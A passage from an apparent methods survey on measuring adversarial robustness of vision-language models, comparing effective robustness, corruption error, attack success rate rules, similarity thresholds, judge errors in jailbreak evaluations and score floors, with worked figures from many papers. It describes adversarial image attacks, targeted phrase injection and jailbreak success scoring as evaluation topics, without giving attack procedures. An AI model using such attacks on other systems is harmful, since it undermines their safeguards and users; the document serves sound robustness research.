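ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

The effective robustness of a model f is acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)), where acc₁ is the standard score, acc₂ is the shifted score, and β gives the shifted score expected of an ordinary model with the same standard score. Suppose ordinary models with a standard score of 0.80 average 0.70 on the shifted test, and those with 0.90 average 0.80. A model that scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on the shifted test then has an effective robustness of +0.05, and one that scores 0.90 and 0.76 has an effective robustness of −0.04.

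To estimate β, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to 78 models that were not specially trained or designed for robustness. They first rescaled both axes with the logit function, which spreads out accuracies near 0 and 100%. The line had an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the standard ImageNet test, but only 0.83 on one set of video frames. They had to fit the line in two pieces on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that one classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while the scores of stronger models rose steeply.

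The method therefore needs many ordinary models. Fox and colleagues tested two, LLaVA and Llama. A line fitted to two points passes exactly through both, so each model would have an effective robustness of zero.

A rough version is possible by fitting a straight line to the scores of the five models other than PNP in Ishmam and colleagues' results. The line predicts an average score of about 8.1 points plus 0.805 times the clean score. LLaVA-7B does best by this measure, at 0.6 points above the line, although ViLT had the smallest absolute and relative drops. ViLT is only 0.2 points above the line, but it is the only one of the five whose clean score is far from the rest, so the fitted line tends to pass close to it. Gaps this small also mean little with so few models. PNP is 15.7 points below the line.

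Taori and colleagues warn that other shifts may follow different trends, and that the expected score may depend on factors besides the clean score, such as the model's architecture. Adversarial attacks call for particular caution because a white-box attacker computes new images for each model, whereas a natural shift uses the same second set of images for every model. The attacked score therefore also depends on how well the optimisation worked, and it apparently did not work well on Llama. Transfer attacks are closer to a natural shift, because the attacker can use the same altered images against every target model.

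A strong white-box attack can also leave no trend to fit. In the 2025 experiments by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder fell from 75.66% to 0.52% on VQA v2 at ε = 4/255, and from 59.04% to zero on OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. If all ordinary models end up near zero, β is near zero for every clean score, and effective robustness is approximately the attacked score.

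High effective robustness doesn't guarantee that a defence is worth using, because the defence might lower the clean and shifted scores together. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here f′ is the model with the defence and f is the same model without it. Relative robustness is a difference in points, and it is separate from both the relative drop and the measure that R-Bench calls relative robustness. On one test of small changes between video frames, classifiers trained on adversarial images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, meaning that on average they did better than their low standard accuracy would predict. The ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, meaning that on average they did worse than ResNet-50 models without adversarial training.

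Relative robustness is easier to apply to attacks because it requires no trend line. But it requires a version of the model without the defence, so it can't compare LLaVA with Llama. It also doesn't account for the clean score. When Malik and colleagues replaced CLIP with their larger robust encoder and retrained LLaVA, the attacked score on TextVQA at ε = 4/255 rose from 0 to 14.54%, a relative robustness of 14.5 points, even though the clean score fell from 44.08% to 24.34%.

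### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced a different kind of ratio in 2019, in a benchmark of corrupted images for classifiers. They divided each model's errors by those of a fixed reference model, the early image classifier AlexNet. For a corruption c with severities s from 1 to 5:

corruption error = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(ref, c, s)

relative corruption error = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(ref, c, s) − E(ref, clean)]

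E is the error rate, f is the model under test, and "ref" is the reference model. A value below 1 means the model did better than the reference. The first ratio compares total errors, and the second compares only the errors that the corruption added. Averaging either ratio over all corruptions gives a single score for the model.

Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank two models in opposite orders. Ishmam and colleagues report error rates for shot noise at five severities. These sum to 1.990 for LLaVA-13B, the model under test, and 2.255 for ViLT, the reference, so the corruption error is 0.88. Subtracting each model's clean error at every severity leaves 0.980 for LLaVA-13B and 0.820 for ViLT, so the relative corruption error is 1.20. LLaVA-13B made fewer mistakes than ViLT on the noisy images, but the noise raised its error rate more.

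Neither ratio corrects for unequal clean scores. For any one corruption, every model has the same denominator, so corruption error ranks models in the same order as their average score on the corrupted images, and relative corruption error ranks them in the same order as their absolute drop. The reference only affects the average over several corruptions, where it keeps corruptions that are hard for all models from dominating the result.

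The same calculation would work for a set of attacks or perturbation budgets if the researchers also ran each one on the reference model. Ishmam and colleagues object that the original measures require a reference model and use the top-1 error of classifiers, which may not suit VQA's partial credit. The relative version is also unreliable when the reference model's error barely changes. ViLT had the same error rate on clean images as after the mildest brightness change, so a ratio for that severity alone would require dividing by zero. Similarly, a white-box attack that worked poorly on the reference model would make every other model look fragile.

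## Attack success rate and what counts as a success

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked items that meet a stated rule for success. Two attacks can have the same ASR and very different effects, because papers use different rules for which items to count and what an attack has to do to succeed.

### Which items the rate covers

In the earlier example, a model got 480 of 1,000 questions right both before and after an attack (a), 220 right only before it (b), 40 right only after it (c) and 260 wrong both times (d). Papers use the name ASR for at least three quantities that come from these counts:

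| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASR over all items | (b + d) / n | 48.0% |
| ASR over initially correct items | b / (a + b) | 31.4% |
| Absolute drop, reported as ASR | (b − c) / n | 18.0% |
| Relative drop, for comparison | (b − c) / (a + b) | 25.7% |

ASR over all items counts every wrong answer under attack as a success, including the 260 that were wrong without the attack, so it always equals 100% minus the attacked score. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also divides successes by all samples, and notes that the result gives the same information as robust accuracy, another name for the attacked score. An attack with no effect would still have an ASR of 30.0% here, because the model gets 30.0% of the clean questions wrong.

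ASR over initially correct items leaves out questions the model already got wrong before the attack. *SoundBreak* (2025), which attacks the audio input of models that take sound, video and text, uses this version so that the models' own errors do not inflate the rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar image classifiers, uses the same formula and lists three names for it: attack success rate, fooling rate and error rate. "Error rate" is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

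*Pay Less Attention to Function Words for Free Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses "ASR" for the absolute drop in score under untargeted attacks on visual grounding, the task of locating an object in an image from a description. For targeted attacks on retrieval, ASR is the average of how often the attacker's chosen result ranks first and how often it ranks in the top five. If those rates were 20% and 60%, the ASR would be 40%.

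Splitting the numerator of the relative drop shows how it relates to ASR over initially correct items:

(b − c) / (a + b) = b / (a + b) − c / (a + b)

relative drop = ASR over initially correct items − c / (a + b)

In the example, the relative drop is 31.4% − 5.7% = 25.7%. The relative drop can never be larger than this ASR, and the two are equal only when the attack corrects no answers. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) makes them equal by attacking only the images that a classifier gets right and leaving the rest unaltered. If the attacker in the example did the same, the 40 accidental corrections would disappear, the attacked score would fall from 52.0% to 48.0%, and the relative drop would rise to 31.4%. The attacked score therefore also depends on whether the attacker altered the questions the model already got wrong.

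A paper that reports the clean score S, the attacked score A and the ASR over initially correct items, r, gives readers enough to rebuild the whole table, provided that the attack covered every item. The share of answers that the attack corrected is:

c / n = A − S(1 − r)

Here that is 0.52 − 0.70 × (1 − 0.314) = 0.04, or 40 questions in 1,000. A negative result would mean that the three figures are inconsistent. The two scores alone don't determine this number, because r could be anywhere from 25.7%, if the attack corrected no wrong answers, to 68.6%, if it corrected all 300. ASR over all items is 48.0% in every case.

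These formulas work only if each answer is marked either right or wrong. When a benchmark gives partial credit, as VQA does, researchers first have to decide how much credit an answer needs to count as correct.

### The relative performance score

ASR over all items rewards attacks on models that already perform poorly. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, a systematization of attacks on image classifiers, raise this objection, and the results they compile include a good example. A transfer attack called LGV had an ASR of 45.4% on the classifier Inception-v3, which gets 23.81% of clean images wrong. The attack therefore added about 21.6 points of error, less than half of the reported rate. (The clean error rate comes from a different paper, so the split is approximate.)

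Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose a relative performance score instead:

relative performance score = (error rate under attack)² − (clean error rate)²

In the running example, this is 0.48² − 0.30² = 0.2304 − 0.0900 = 0.140. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is zero when the attack leaves the error rate unchanged and negative when the model does better on the attacked inputs than on the clean ones.

The score is a difference of squares, so it also equals 0.18 × 0.78, where 0.18 is the absolute drop and 0.78 is the sum of the two error rates. That sum is larger for a weaker model. An 18-point drop scores 0.068 if the error rate rises from 10% to 28%, but 0.212 if it rises from 50% to 68%. The attack on the weaker model scores about three times as high for the same net number of new errors, which is odd for a measure meant to stop rewarding attacks on poor models.

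The attack score does not consistently reflect the share of its clean score that a model loses. The weaker model had less to lose, and it lost 36% of its clean score while the stronger one lost 20%, which could justify a higher attack score on the weaker model. But if an attack brought both models down to zero, each would lose 100% of its clean score, yet the attack would score 0.99 on the stronger model and 0.75 on the weaker one. Fenaux and Kerschbaum say they believe their score is fairer than subtracting the clean error rate, but they do not derive the squares from any stated requirement. The absolute and relative drops are easier to interpret, and both already give an ineffective attack a value of zero.

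The score also works only with ASR over all items. Using the 31.4% by mistake gives 0.314² − 0.30² = 0.009, which wrongly suggests that the attack had almost no effect. This mistake is easy to make when collecting ASRs from many papers. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list an ASR of 19.14% for another transfer attack, SSAH, on the classifier VGG-16. VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of the same design, gets 29.05% of clean images wrong. An attack is unlikely to make a classifier more accurate, so the 19.14% probably does not count all errors. Fenaux and Kerschbaum had no clean error rate for VGG-16 and did not calculate a score for SSAH.

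### Limits on the attacker

A wrong answer may not be enough for an attack to count as a success. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveyed 20 attacks that work without access to a classifier's weights. Some of the original papers required the altered image to stay within a set distance of the original, some limited the number of queries to the classifier, and others did neither. On Inception-v3, Square had an attack success rate of 92.2%, against 100% for ZO-ADMM (98% in the survey's own table). Square's figure counts only images that stayed within the distance limit, while ZO-ADMM's counts any misclassified image however much the attack changed it, so Square may well be the stronger attack despite its lower rate.

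A success rule can also require that the attack go unnoticed. The 2021 paper on RobustBench multiplies ASR by the share of altered images that a detector misses. If a detector caught three-quarters of them, an ASR of 48.0% would become 12.0%, assuming it caught successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often.

### Changed answers and chosen answers

For written answers, the loosest rule counts any change from the model's original answer. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, describe an attack that stops searching once the answer changes. They report an ASR of 78.05% for it on ViLT with VQA v2 questions, and 50.36% for an older attack, SSP. They also had crowd workers rate 650 of ViLT's answers under each attack, shown with the original images and questions. Three workers rated each answer, and the majority rating was used.

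| Rating of ViLT's answer | SSP | VLATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely correct | 413 (63.5%) | 307 (47.2%) |
| Not sure | 58 (8.9%) | 56 (8.6%) |
| Definitely wrong | 179 (27.5%) | 287 (44.2%) |

For both attacks, the share of answers that workers rated definitely wrong is a little over half the automatic ASR. If the automatic rule counts any changed answer, a likely reason for the gap is that answers often changed without becoming wrong, for example from "white" to "off-white". The human figures may also overstate the damage, because the workers rated only answers given under attack, and some of the wrong ones may have been wrong on the clean inputs too. The choice of rule matters less for comparing the two attacks. VLATTACK's rate is about 1.6 times SSP's under either rule, although its lead shrinks from 27.7 points to 16.6.

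Success needs a much stricter definition when the attacker wants the model to produce a particular phrase. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) compared 6,615 pairs of responses from four open vision-language models. Each pair contains a model's answers to the same question about a clean image and an altered one. They separately measured how much the answer changed and whether it contained anything related to the attacker's target phrase.

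| Success rule | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Wording less than 0.85 similar to the clean answer | 66.4% |
| Substantial or complete change, according to a model judge | 46.6% |
| Any trace of the target | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The target or a close variant of it | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| The target itself, verbatim or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

Liu and Lao say that disturbed answers are roughly 90 times as common as answers with any trace of the target. That fits 66.4% divided by 0.756%, which is 88. In one passage they base the ratio on the 46.6% instead, which would give about 62. By either calculation, an ASR based on changed answers would give almost no information about the attacker's chance of inserting a chosen phrase.

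The overall rate of 66.4% is far from the rate for any of the four models. The attack disturbed between 98.6% and 100% of answers from three of them and none from the fourth, BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs. The two measures of change also give different results. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the wording changed enough to count in every pair, but the judge found a substantial change in only 56.2%, apparently because many answers said much the same thing in different words.

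The figures for traces of the target depend on the judge, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and Lao write that they calibrated it against a "human labeller", but the labeller was another model, Claude Opus 4.7. The two models' labels for the target had a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is evidence that the models agree, but people might have labelled the answers differently.

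The calibration also gives little evidence of how many traces the judge missed. At a rate of 0.756%, a random sample of 100 pairs would contain fewer than one trace on average, so Liu and Lao added ten known cases to their sample. A judge could recognise those and still miss less obvious traces, but it would have to miss thousands to close the gap.

### Keywords and similarity thresholds

A keyword rule searches the response for a fixed word or phrase, so it needs no judge, but it misses paraphrases. In one case, Liu and Lao's judge counted a response about an account number as a partial success when the target mentioned a card number. A keyword can also appear in the clean answer, so Liu and Lao count only content absent from it.

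*On Success and Simplicity* tests its attack on large vision-language models by asking them whether a text matches an image, and counts a success if the response contains the label "mismatch". It excludes queries that return no response from the total. If 100 queries produced 20 empty responses and 40 mismatches, the attack success rate would be 50%, although only 40% of the queries succeeded. The rule checks only the response after the attack, so it would also count pairs that the model already called mismatched before the attack, unless the researchers filtered them out. The attack alters the text as well as the image, so "mismatch" may be the right answer if the new words no longer describe the picture.

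Many recent targeted attacks use a similarity threshold to define success. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) has the target model describe the attacked image and the attacker's target image, each in one sentence of up to 20 words. A judge model then rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The prompt tells the judge to ignore fine details and give some credit for a shared topic, so two different beach scenes might score well above zero. A threshold of 0.5 could be much harder to reach with a stricter prompt.

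*One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) defines the success rate at a threshold τ as the percentage of items whose similarity sᵢ exceeds it, and compares this with the average similarity:

ASR(τ) = 100 × (number of items with sᵢ > τ) / N

average similarity = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Changing the threshold τ can reverse which of two attacks has the higher ASR, but it does not affect their average similarities. Suppose one attack has a similarity score of 0.6 on all ten of its images, while another has 0.9 on five and 0.1 on the other five. Their averages are 0.6 and 0.5. At τ = 0.5, the first attack has an ASR of 100% and the second 50%. At τ = 0.7, the first has an ASR of 0% and the second still has 50%.

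The effect is large in practice. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the same attack had these success rates at three thresholds:

| Target model | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31% | 11% | 7% |

At a still more lenient threshold, the attack success rate for GPT-5 was 97%. GPT-5 looks about twice as vulnerable as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a threshold of 0.5 and about four times as vulnerable at 0.7. It also looks more vulnerable than Gemini-3.5-Flash until the threshold reaches 0.8, where the two are nearly equal. By comparison, rewording the prompt changed the success rate by at most 3 percentage points.

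The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* reports that its attack leads at thresholds of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8, and that its proportional lead over the runner-up tends to grow as the threshold rises. At 0.8, its average ASR is 19%, against 11% for each of two older attacks. Reporting only one threshold could therefore make the same attack look like a modest or a large advance, depending on which one is chosen.

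### When the judge is wrong

The best evidence on judge errors comes from tests of how often jailbreaks get harmful output from language models. These tests don't measure benchmark accuracy, and multiple-choice benchmarks don't need a judge. But judge errors affect the measured success rate in the same way whenever a model decides whether a written answer counts as a success.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, and the resulting attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Humans labeled 48 responses, or 4.6%, as successes. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 responses, but 39 of the 48 human-labeled successes were among the 112 on which they disagreed.

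An evaluator can get the total roughly right while flagging the wrong responses. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 58 responses, or 5.6%, only one percentage point above the human figure. But only 13 of those were successes according to the human labels, and the tool missed the other 35 of the 48 successes. The ASR also depends on the cutoff. When a judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, and counting only the top rating gave 1.3%.

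When two scoring methods give different attack success rates (ASRs), the gap alone doesn't show which one is wrong, because they may measure different things. *COPEX* (2026), which tests language-model agents that use tools, scored six attacks with fixed rules and with a model judge. The average ASR was 76.7% under the rules and 83.3% under the judge. The rules check the record of what the agent did, while the judge assesses the meaning of the result.

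Judge errors can also change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after correction. The correction multiplies the reported ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also consider harmful. In a made-up example, an attack with a reported ASR of 60% and a judge precision of 40% has a corrected ASR of 24%. It falls behind an attack with a reported ASR of 40% and a judge precision of 80%, which has a corrected ASR of 32%.

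The attack that fell to last place generates many responses and succeeds if the judge flags any one of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, an attack that generates 100 harmless responses has a 63% chance of at least one false success, compared with 1% for an attack that generates only one.

The paper's title overstates how bad the judges are in general. Its human raters saw only responses that an initial judge had already flagged, and the main accuracy test used equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Most of the obvious refusals were therefore missing, and the judges would probably do better on a full set of responses. Precision was poor all the same. Of the 6,642 flagged responses, people rated 1,437 as harmful, or about 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count and 22% beside the harmless one, apparently by mistake.)

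Correcting for precision removes false successes but does not restore the ones that the judge missed. That requires dividing by the judge's recall, the share of all real successes that it flags:

actual success rate = reported ASR × precision / recall

Suppose the judge flagged half of the real successes for the attack with a corrected rate of 24%, and 80% for the attack with a corrected rate of 32%. Their actual success rates would be 48% and 40%, which would restore the original order. Researchers can estimate the judge's recall only if people also label a sample of the responses it did not flag.

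## Score floors, score scales and averages over benchmarks

The relative drop is the fall in score divided by the clean score, so it reaches 100% only when the attacked score is zero. On a test with four options per question, a model that picks at random gets about 25% right. A model that falls from 80% to 25% is therefore doing no better than random guessing, but its relative drop is only 69%.

One remedy is to measure both scores from the floor, the score a model gets without using the image. With S for the clean score, A for the attacked score and F for the floor:

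above-floor drop = (S − A) / (S − F)

This can reverse a comparison. Suppose an attack hits two models on a four-option test, where chance puts the floor at 25%:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 80% | 45% |
| Attacked score | 40% | 28% |
| Absolute drop | 40 points | 17 points |
| Relative drop | 50% | 38% |
| Above-floor drop | 73% | 85% |

X has the larger absolute and relative drops, but Y has the larger above-floor drop. Y lost 17 of its 20 points above chance (85%), while X lost 40 of its 55 (73%). Subtracting the floor shrinks the denominator, which makes the result less stable for weak models. If both attacked scores were two points higher, Y's above-floor drop would fall from 85% to 75%, and X's only from 73% to 69%.

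The chance level depends on the mix of right answers as well as the number of options. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA answered 94% of 300 yes/no questions correctly with the images and 50% without them. Without an image it answered "no" every time, and "no" was right for half of the questions. If "no" had been right for 70% of them, the same behaviour would have scored 70%. With part of each image blacked out, at two strengths, LLaVA scored 88% and 78%. The fall from 94% to 78% is a relative drop of 17%, but 36% of the 44 points that the images had added.

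### Scores below chance

An attacked model can score below chance. Random guessing on a four-option test is right a quarter of the time because the guesses are unrelated to the right answers, whereas an untargeted attack usually pushes the model away from the right answer. If that works on every question, the score is zero. A model that falls from 80% to 10% on such a test has an above-floor drop of 127%, which means that the attack pushed it toward wrong answers as well as depriving it of information.

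A score of exactly 25% under attack doesn't prove that the model was guessing. If the model originally answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, an attack that made 55 of those answers wrong and changed no others would also leave it at 25%. Readers need the answers to individual questions to tell these cases apart.

### What the question gives away

A model can often beat chance without seeing the image. *MMGist* (2026) gave models only the text of benchmark questions and sampled eight responses to each. Text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a benchmark of expert knowledge. The paper attributes this to questions whose wording or options leave only one plausible answer, and to questions that ask for a fact the language model has already learned.

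An attack that only destroys the image's content can lower the score by about S − T, where T is the text-only score. For example, if a model scores 90% on both benchmarks with images and its text-only scores match those above, destroying the images would lower its score by 23.3 points on AI2D and 38.8 on MMMU. An attack that took 20 points off each score would lower both by 22% in relative terms, but it would remove 86% of what the images contributed on AI2D and 52% on MMMU.

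The gap between benchmarks can be much wider than this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared the accuracy of five commercial models with and without images in ten domains. The images added 77.3 percentage points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, and 1.2 points on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. An attack that stopped a model from using images at all could therefore lower its MedXpertQA-MM score by only about one point, and the model would look highly robust.

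The paper presents these figures as exploratory. An output cap cut off some long answers, and GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 78.9% of the questions without an image, so its gains are calculated from 805 questions that are not a random sample. I would trust the contrast between the two benchmarks more than the exact values.

In the same experiment, at least one of the five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions, or 46.1%. This figure is easy to misuse because it is not the text-only score of any single model. If five models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 76% of the time. The paper says that such counts mean little for yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

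An attack can lower scores much further on some benchmarks. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), removing the image lowered the scores of six open models by 34 to 61 points on the benchmark's easiest form of question, and no sizable group of questions was solvable from text alone.

### Measuring the image-free floor

The usual control removes the image and changes nothing else. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, does this by keeping the prompt and scoring rules of the full test. It also runs a second control that removes the question but keeps the image and the answer options, because earlier work found that models can do well from the options alone. Only the image-free run gives a floor for attacks on images, but the question-free run helps explain why that floor may be above chance.

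The result depends on what takes the image's place. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tried three controls on a task about possessive words:

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |

GPT-4o scored far lower with an unrelated image than with no image, while Llama-4-Scout scored higher. An unrelated image seems to me the closer comparison for most attacks, because an adversarial image still shows the model something, often something that isn't there. A researcher who used GPT-4o's no-image score of 70.3% as the floor could mistake an attack that worked like an unrelated image for a more sophisticated one.

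Removing the image can also lower a model's score because the model handles text-only input poorly. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that vision-language models often do worse on text-only questions than the language models they are built on. Replacing each image with a written description lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 88.29% to 72.30%. Descriptions leave things out, but some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar kind of input. The text-only score of the model under attack can therefore understate how well the questions can be answered without the images, while the score of a different language model may overstate how well the attacked model can answer them that way. It is best to measure the floor on the model under attack and state which control was used.

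Results from Malik and colleagues may show one attack lowering a score to the image-free floor and a stronger attack lowering it further. APGD-Ensemble, which runs several attacks and retries the questions on which earlier ones failed, brought LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder close to zero on VQA v2. Under plain APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the same model scored 34.72% at ε = 2/255, 34.80% at 4/255 and 33.82% at 8/255, so quadrupling ε made almost no difference. Perhaps the weaker attack made the image useless and the model guessed from the question, while the stronger attack made it get even the guessable questions wrong.

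This reading may be wrong. The paper gives no score for the model without images, so readers can't check whether the model's floor is near 34%. In their 2026 follow-up, Malik and colleagues explain that plain APGD pushes the model away from only one of the accepted answers, so the model might have moved to another accepted answer. The 2025 paper's table of transfer results also reports 33.42% at ε = 4/255 on images that the ensemble attack made for this model, but the main table reports 0.52%. The paper does not explain the difference.

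### Similarity scores

Captioning scores also have floors, which vary by metric. A CIDEr score of 0 means that almost none of the model's captioning performance is left. Malik and colleagues recorded a CIDEr score of 0 when an attack forced LLaVA to output a fixed irrelevant sentence. When APGD-Ensemble at ε = 8/255 made the model describe something else, its score on COCO fell from 126.49 to 2.41.

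CLIP similarity, by contrast, can be well above zero even for unrelated texts. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2024) tested targeted attacks on five models. They drew a random target caption for each image and used CLIP's text encoders to measure how similar the model's description was to it. On clean images, where the description had no reason to resemble the target, the average similarity was between 40.2 and 48.1 (they multiply the cosine by 100). This baseline also depends on the encoder. For LLaVA-7B, it was 48.1 with one version of CLIP and 33.7 with another.

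On a captioning model called ViECap, clean images scored a similarity of 44.2. An older attack, AttackBard, raised this to 46.5, and Chain of Attack raised it to 82.3. AttackBard's score is almost halfway to a perfect match, although the attack added only 2.3 points. Chain of Attack's score is 1.8 times AttackBard's, but its rise above the clean level is about 17 times as large. Xie and colleagues make a related complaint, that readers cannot tell from a rise from 40 to 45 whether an attack succeeded.

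Comparing a caption with the image itself uses another part of the scale. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, measured how well captions matched the original photographs. Correct captions did not come anywhere near 100. The eight models they tested averaged between 30.4 and 32.6 on clean images. For one of them, Otter, the results were:

| Condition | CLIP score | Relative drop | Captions judged wrong |
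|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 30.87 | – | – |
| Slight random noise | 30.84 | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| End-to-end attack | 26.52 | 14.1% | 81.2% |
| VT-Attack | 16.76 | 45.7% | 91.4% |

The last column comes from a separate test with ten prompts instead of one, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Even so, a relative drop of 14% accompanied a success rate of 81%. A wrong caption can still share a setting or a type of object with the photograph, which raises its CLIP score. The success rate also has a floor, since people judged 8.9% of the captions wrong when the images contained only slight noise.

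Wang and colleagues do not report what an unrelated caption would score. If it scored 15, VT-Attack would have removed 89% of the similarity above that floor, or 68% if it scored 10. Researchers can easily find the real figure by scoring each photograph against another photograph's caption.

### What survives a change of scale

Many scores have no natural zero or unit, so it helps to know which comparisons depend on them. Suppose someone converts every score S into a new score αS + β, with α above zero. The clean score becomes αS + β, the attacked score becomes αA + β, and β cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

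(αS + β) − (αA + β) = α(S − A)

The other measures follow from this.

| Measure | Value on the new scale | Same as before? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | α(S − A) | only if α = 1 |
| Ratio of two absolute drops | (S₁ − A₁) / (S₂ − A₂) | always |
| Relative drop | α(S − A) / (αS + β) | only if β = 0 |
| Above-floor drop | (S − A) / (S − F) | always, if F is converted too |

Multiplying CIDEr by 100 changes only α, so it doesn't change relative drops, but moving the scale's zero does. Some programs convert a cosine to a 0-to-1 scale by adding 1 and halving the result. This turns Otter's clean score of 0.3087 into 0.654 and its score under VT-Attack of 0.1676 into 0.584. The relative drop shrinks from 45.7% to 10.8%, although the captions are the same. The end-to-end attack's drop is 31% of VT-Attack's on either scale.

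Correcting for chance also changes the scale. On a four-option test, (S − 25)/75 turns chance into 0 and a perfect score into 1, and the relative drop on that scale equals the above-floor drop on the original scale. Switching from accuracy to error rate (α = −1, β = 100) can also reverse a ranking. The corruption metric in Robust-LLaVA divides by the score at the mildest severity, so it depends on the position of zero in the same way.

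These results apply only within a single score scale. The ratio of two score drops is a valid way to compare two attacks on the same benchmark, but a drop of 10 CIDEr points can't be compared directly with a drop of 10 accuracy points because the scales have no common unit.

### Averaging unlike scores

Papers often average such drops anyway. To find out whether combining two image encoders makes LLaVA more robust, Malik and colleagues tested several pairs. With both of their own robust encoders, the scores under APGD-Ensemble at ε = 8/255 were:

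| Benchmark | Metric | Clean | Attacked | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | CIDEr × 100 | 108.89 | 48.24 | 60.65 | 56% |
| Flickr30k | CIDEr × 100 | 62.64 | 22.89 | 39.75 | 63% |
| TextVQA | VQA accuracy (%) | 24.64 | 10.56 | 14.08 | 57% |
| "Average" | none | 65.39 | 27.23 | 38.16 | 58% |

The attack did similar damage on all three benchmarks when measured by relative drop. Yet the two captioning benchmarks account for about 88% of the average absolute drop, because CIDEr scores are larger numbers. The average of 65.39 can't be read as a percentage of correct answers.

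Captioning's 88% share of the average drop depends on the convention of multiplying CIDEr by 100. Without that multiplication, the clean scores would be 1.09, 0.63 and 24.64, and captioning's share would be about 7%.

A change of unit can even reverse a ranking. At ε = 4/255, LLaVA with the larger of the two robust encoders, ViT-G, had CIDEr scores of 76.59 on COCO and 38.75 on Flickr30k, and scored 14.54% on TextVQA. With the smaller encoder, ViT-H, it scored 73.60, 34.62 and 15.90%. ViT-G has the higher published average, 43.29 to 41.37. If the CIDEr scores were not multiplied by 100, ViT-H would be ahead, 5.66 to 5.23, because TextVQA, the only benchmark on which it did better, would have more weight in the average.

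Taking the relative drop of the average does not remove the problem. Write Sᵢ for the clean score on benchmark i and rᵢ for the relative drop there. The relative drop of the average is then

Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = Sᵢ / ΣSⱼ

so each benchmark counts in proportion to its clean score. In the table, COCO has a weight of 56%, Flickr30k 32% and TextVQA 13%. The result of 58.4% is close to the plain average of the three relative drops, 58.8%, only because the three are so similar. If the attack had instead brought TextVQA to zero and left the captions untouched, the relative drop of the average would be 13%, and the average of the relative drops would be 33%.

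The 2026 follow-up avoids mixing metrics by averaging the two captioning benchmarks separately from the four VQA benchmarks. This reveals something that a single figure would hide. Training on adversarial images raised the captioning average under APGD-Ensemble from 41.6 to 43.5, and the VQA average from 25.9% to 30.2%. The defence helped much more with questions than with captions, at least in proportion to where each started. (Averaging percentage gains brings difficulties of its own.)

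An average over benchmarks that share a metric can still mislead if the benchmarks have different floors. Suppose an attack destroys every image and has no other effect. Based on the figures in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the score would drop by 77.3 points on DocVQA and 1.2 on MedXpertQA-MM, for an average of 39.3. Adding the medical benchmark to a paper that used only DocVQA would roughly halve the reported drop, although the model loses all image information on both. Researchers could therefore make a model look robust by choosing benchmarks where the image hardly affects the score.

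Averaging the above-floor drops would correct for this, since destroying the image would then count as a 100% drop on each benchmark. But the ratio becomes unreliable when the image adds almost nothing to the score. On MedXpertQA-MM, an ordinary fluctuation of three points would count as an above-floor drop of 250% and could dominate the average. It is better to leave such a benchmark out of the average and report its clean, attacked and image-free scores separately.

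## Relative improvement of one attack over another

Papers that introduce a new attack usually compare it with an older one, the baseline attack, and many express the result as a percentage improvement. Write C for the clean score, A₀ for the score under the baseline attack and A₁ for the score under the new one. At least three quantities go by the name "improvement":

extra points lost = A₀ − A₁

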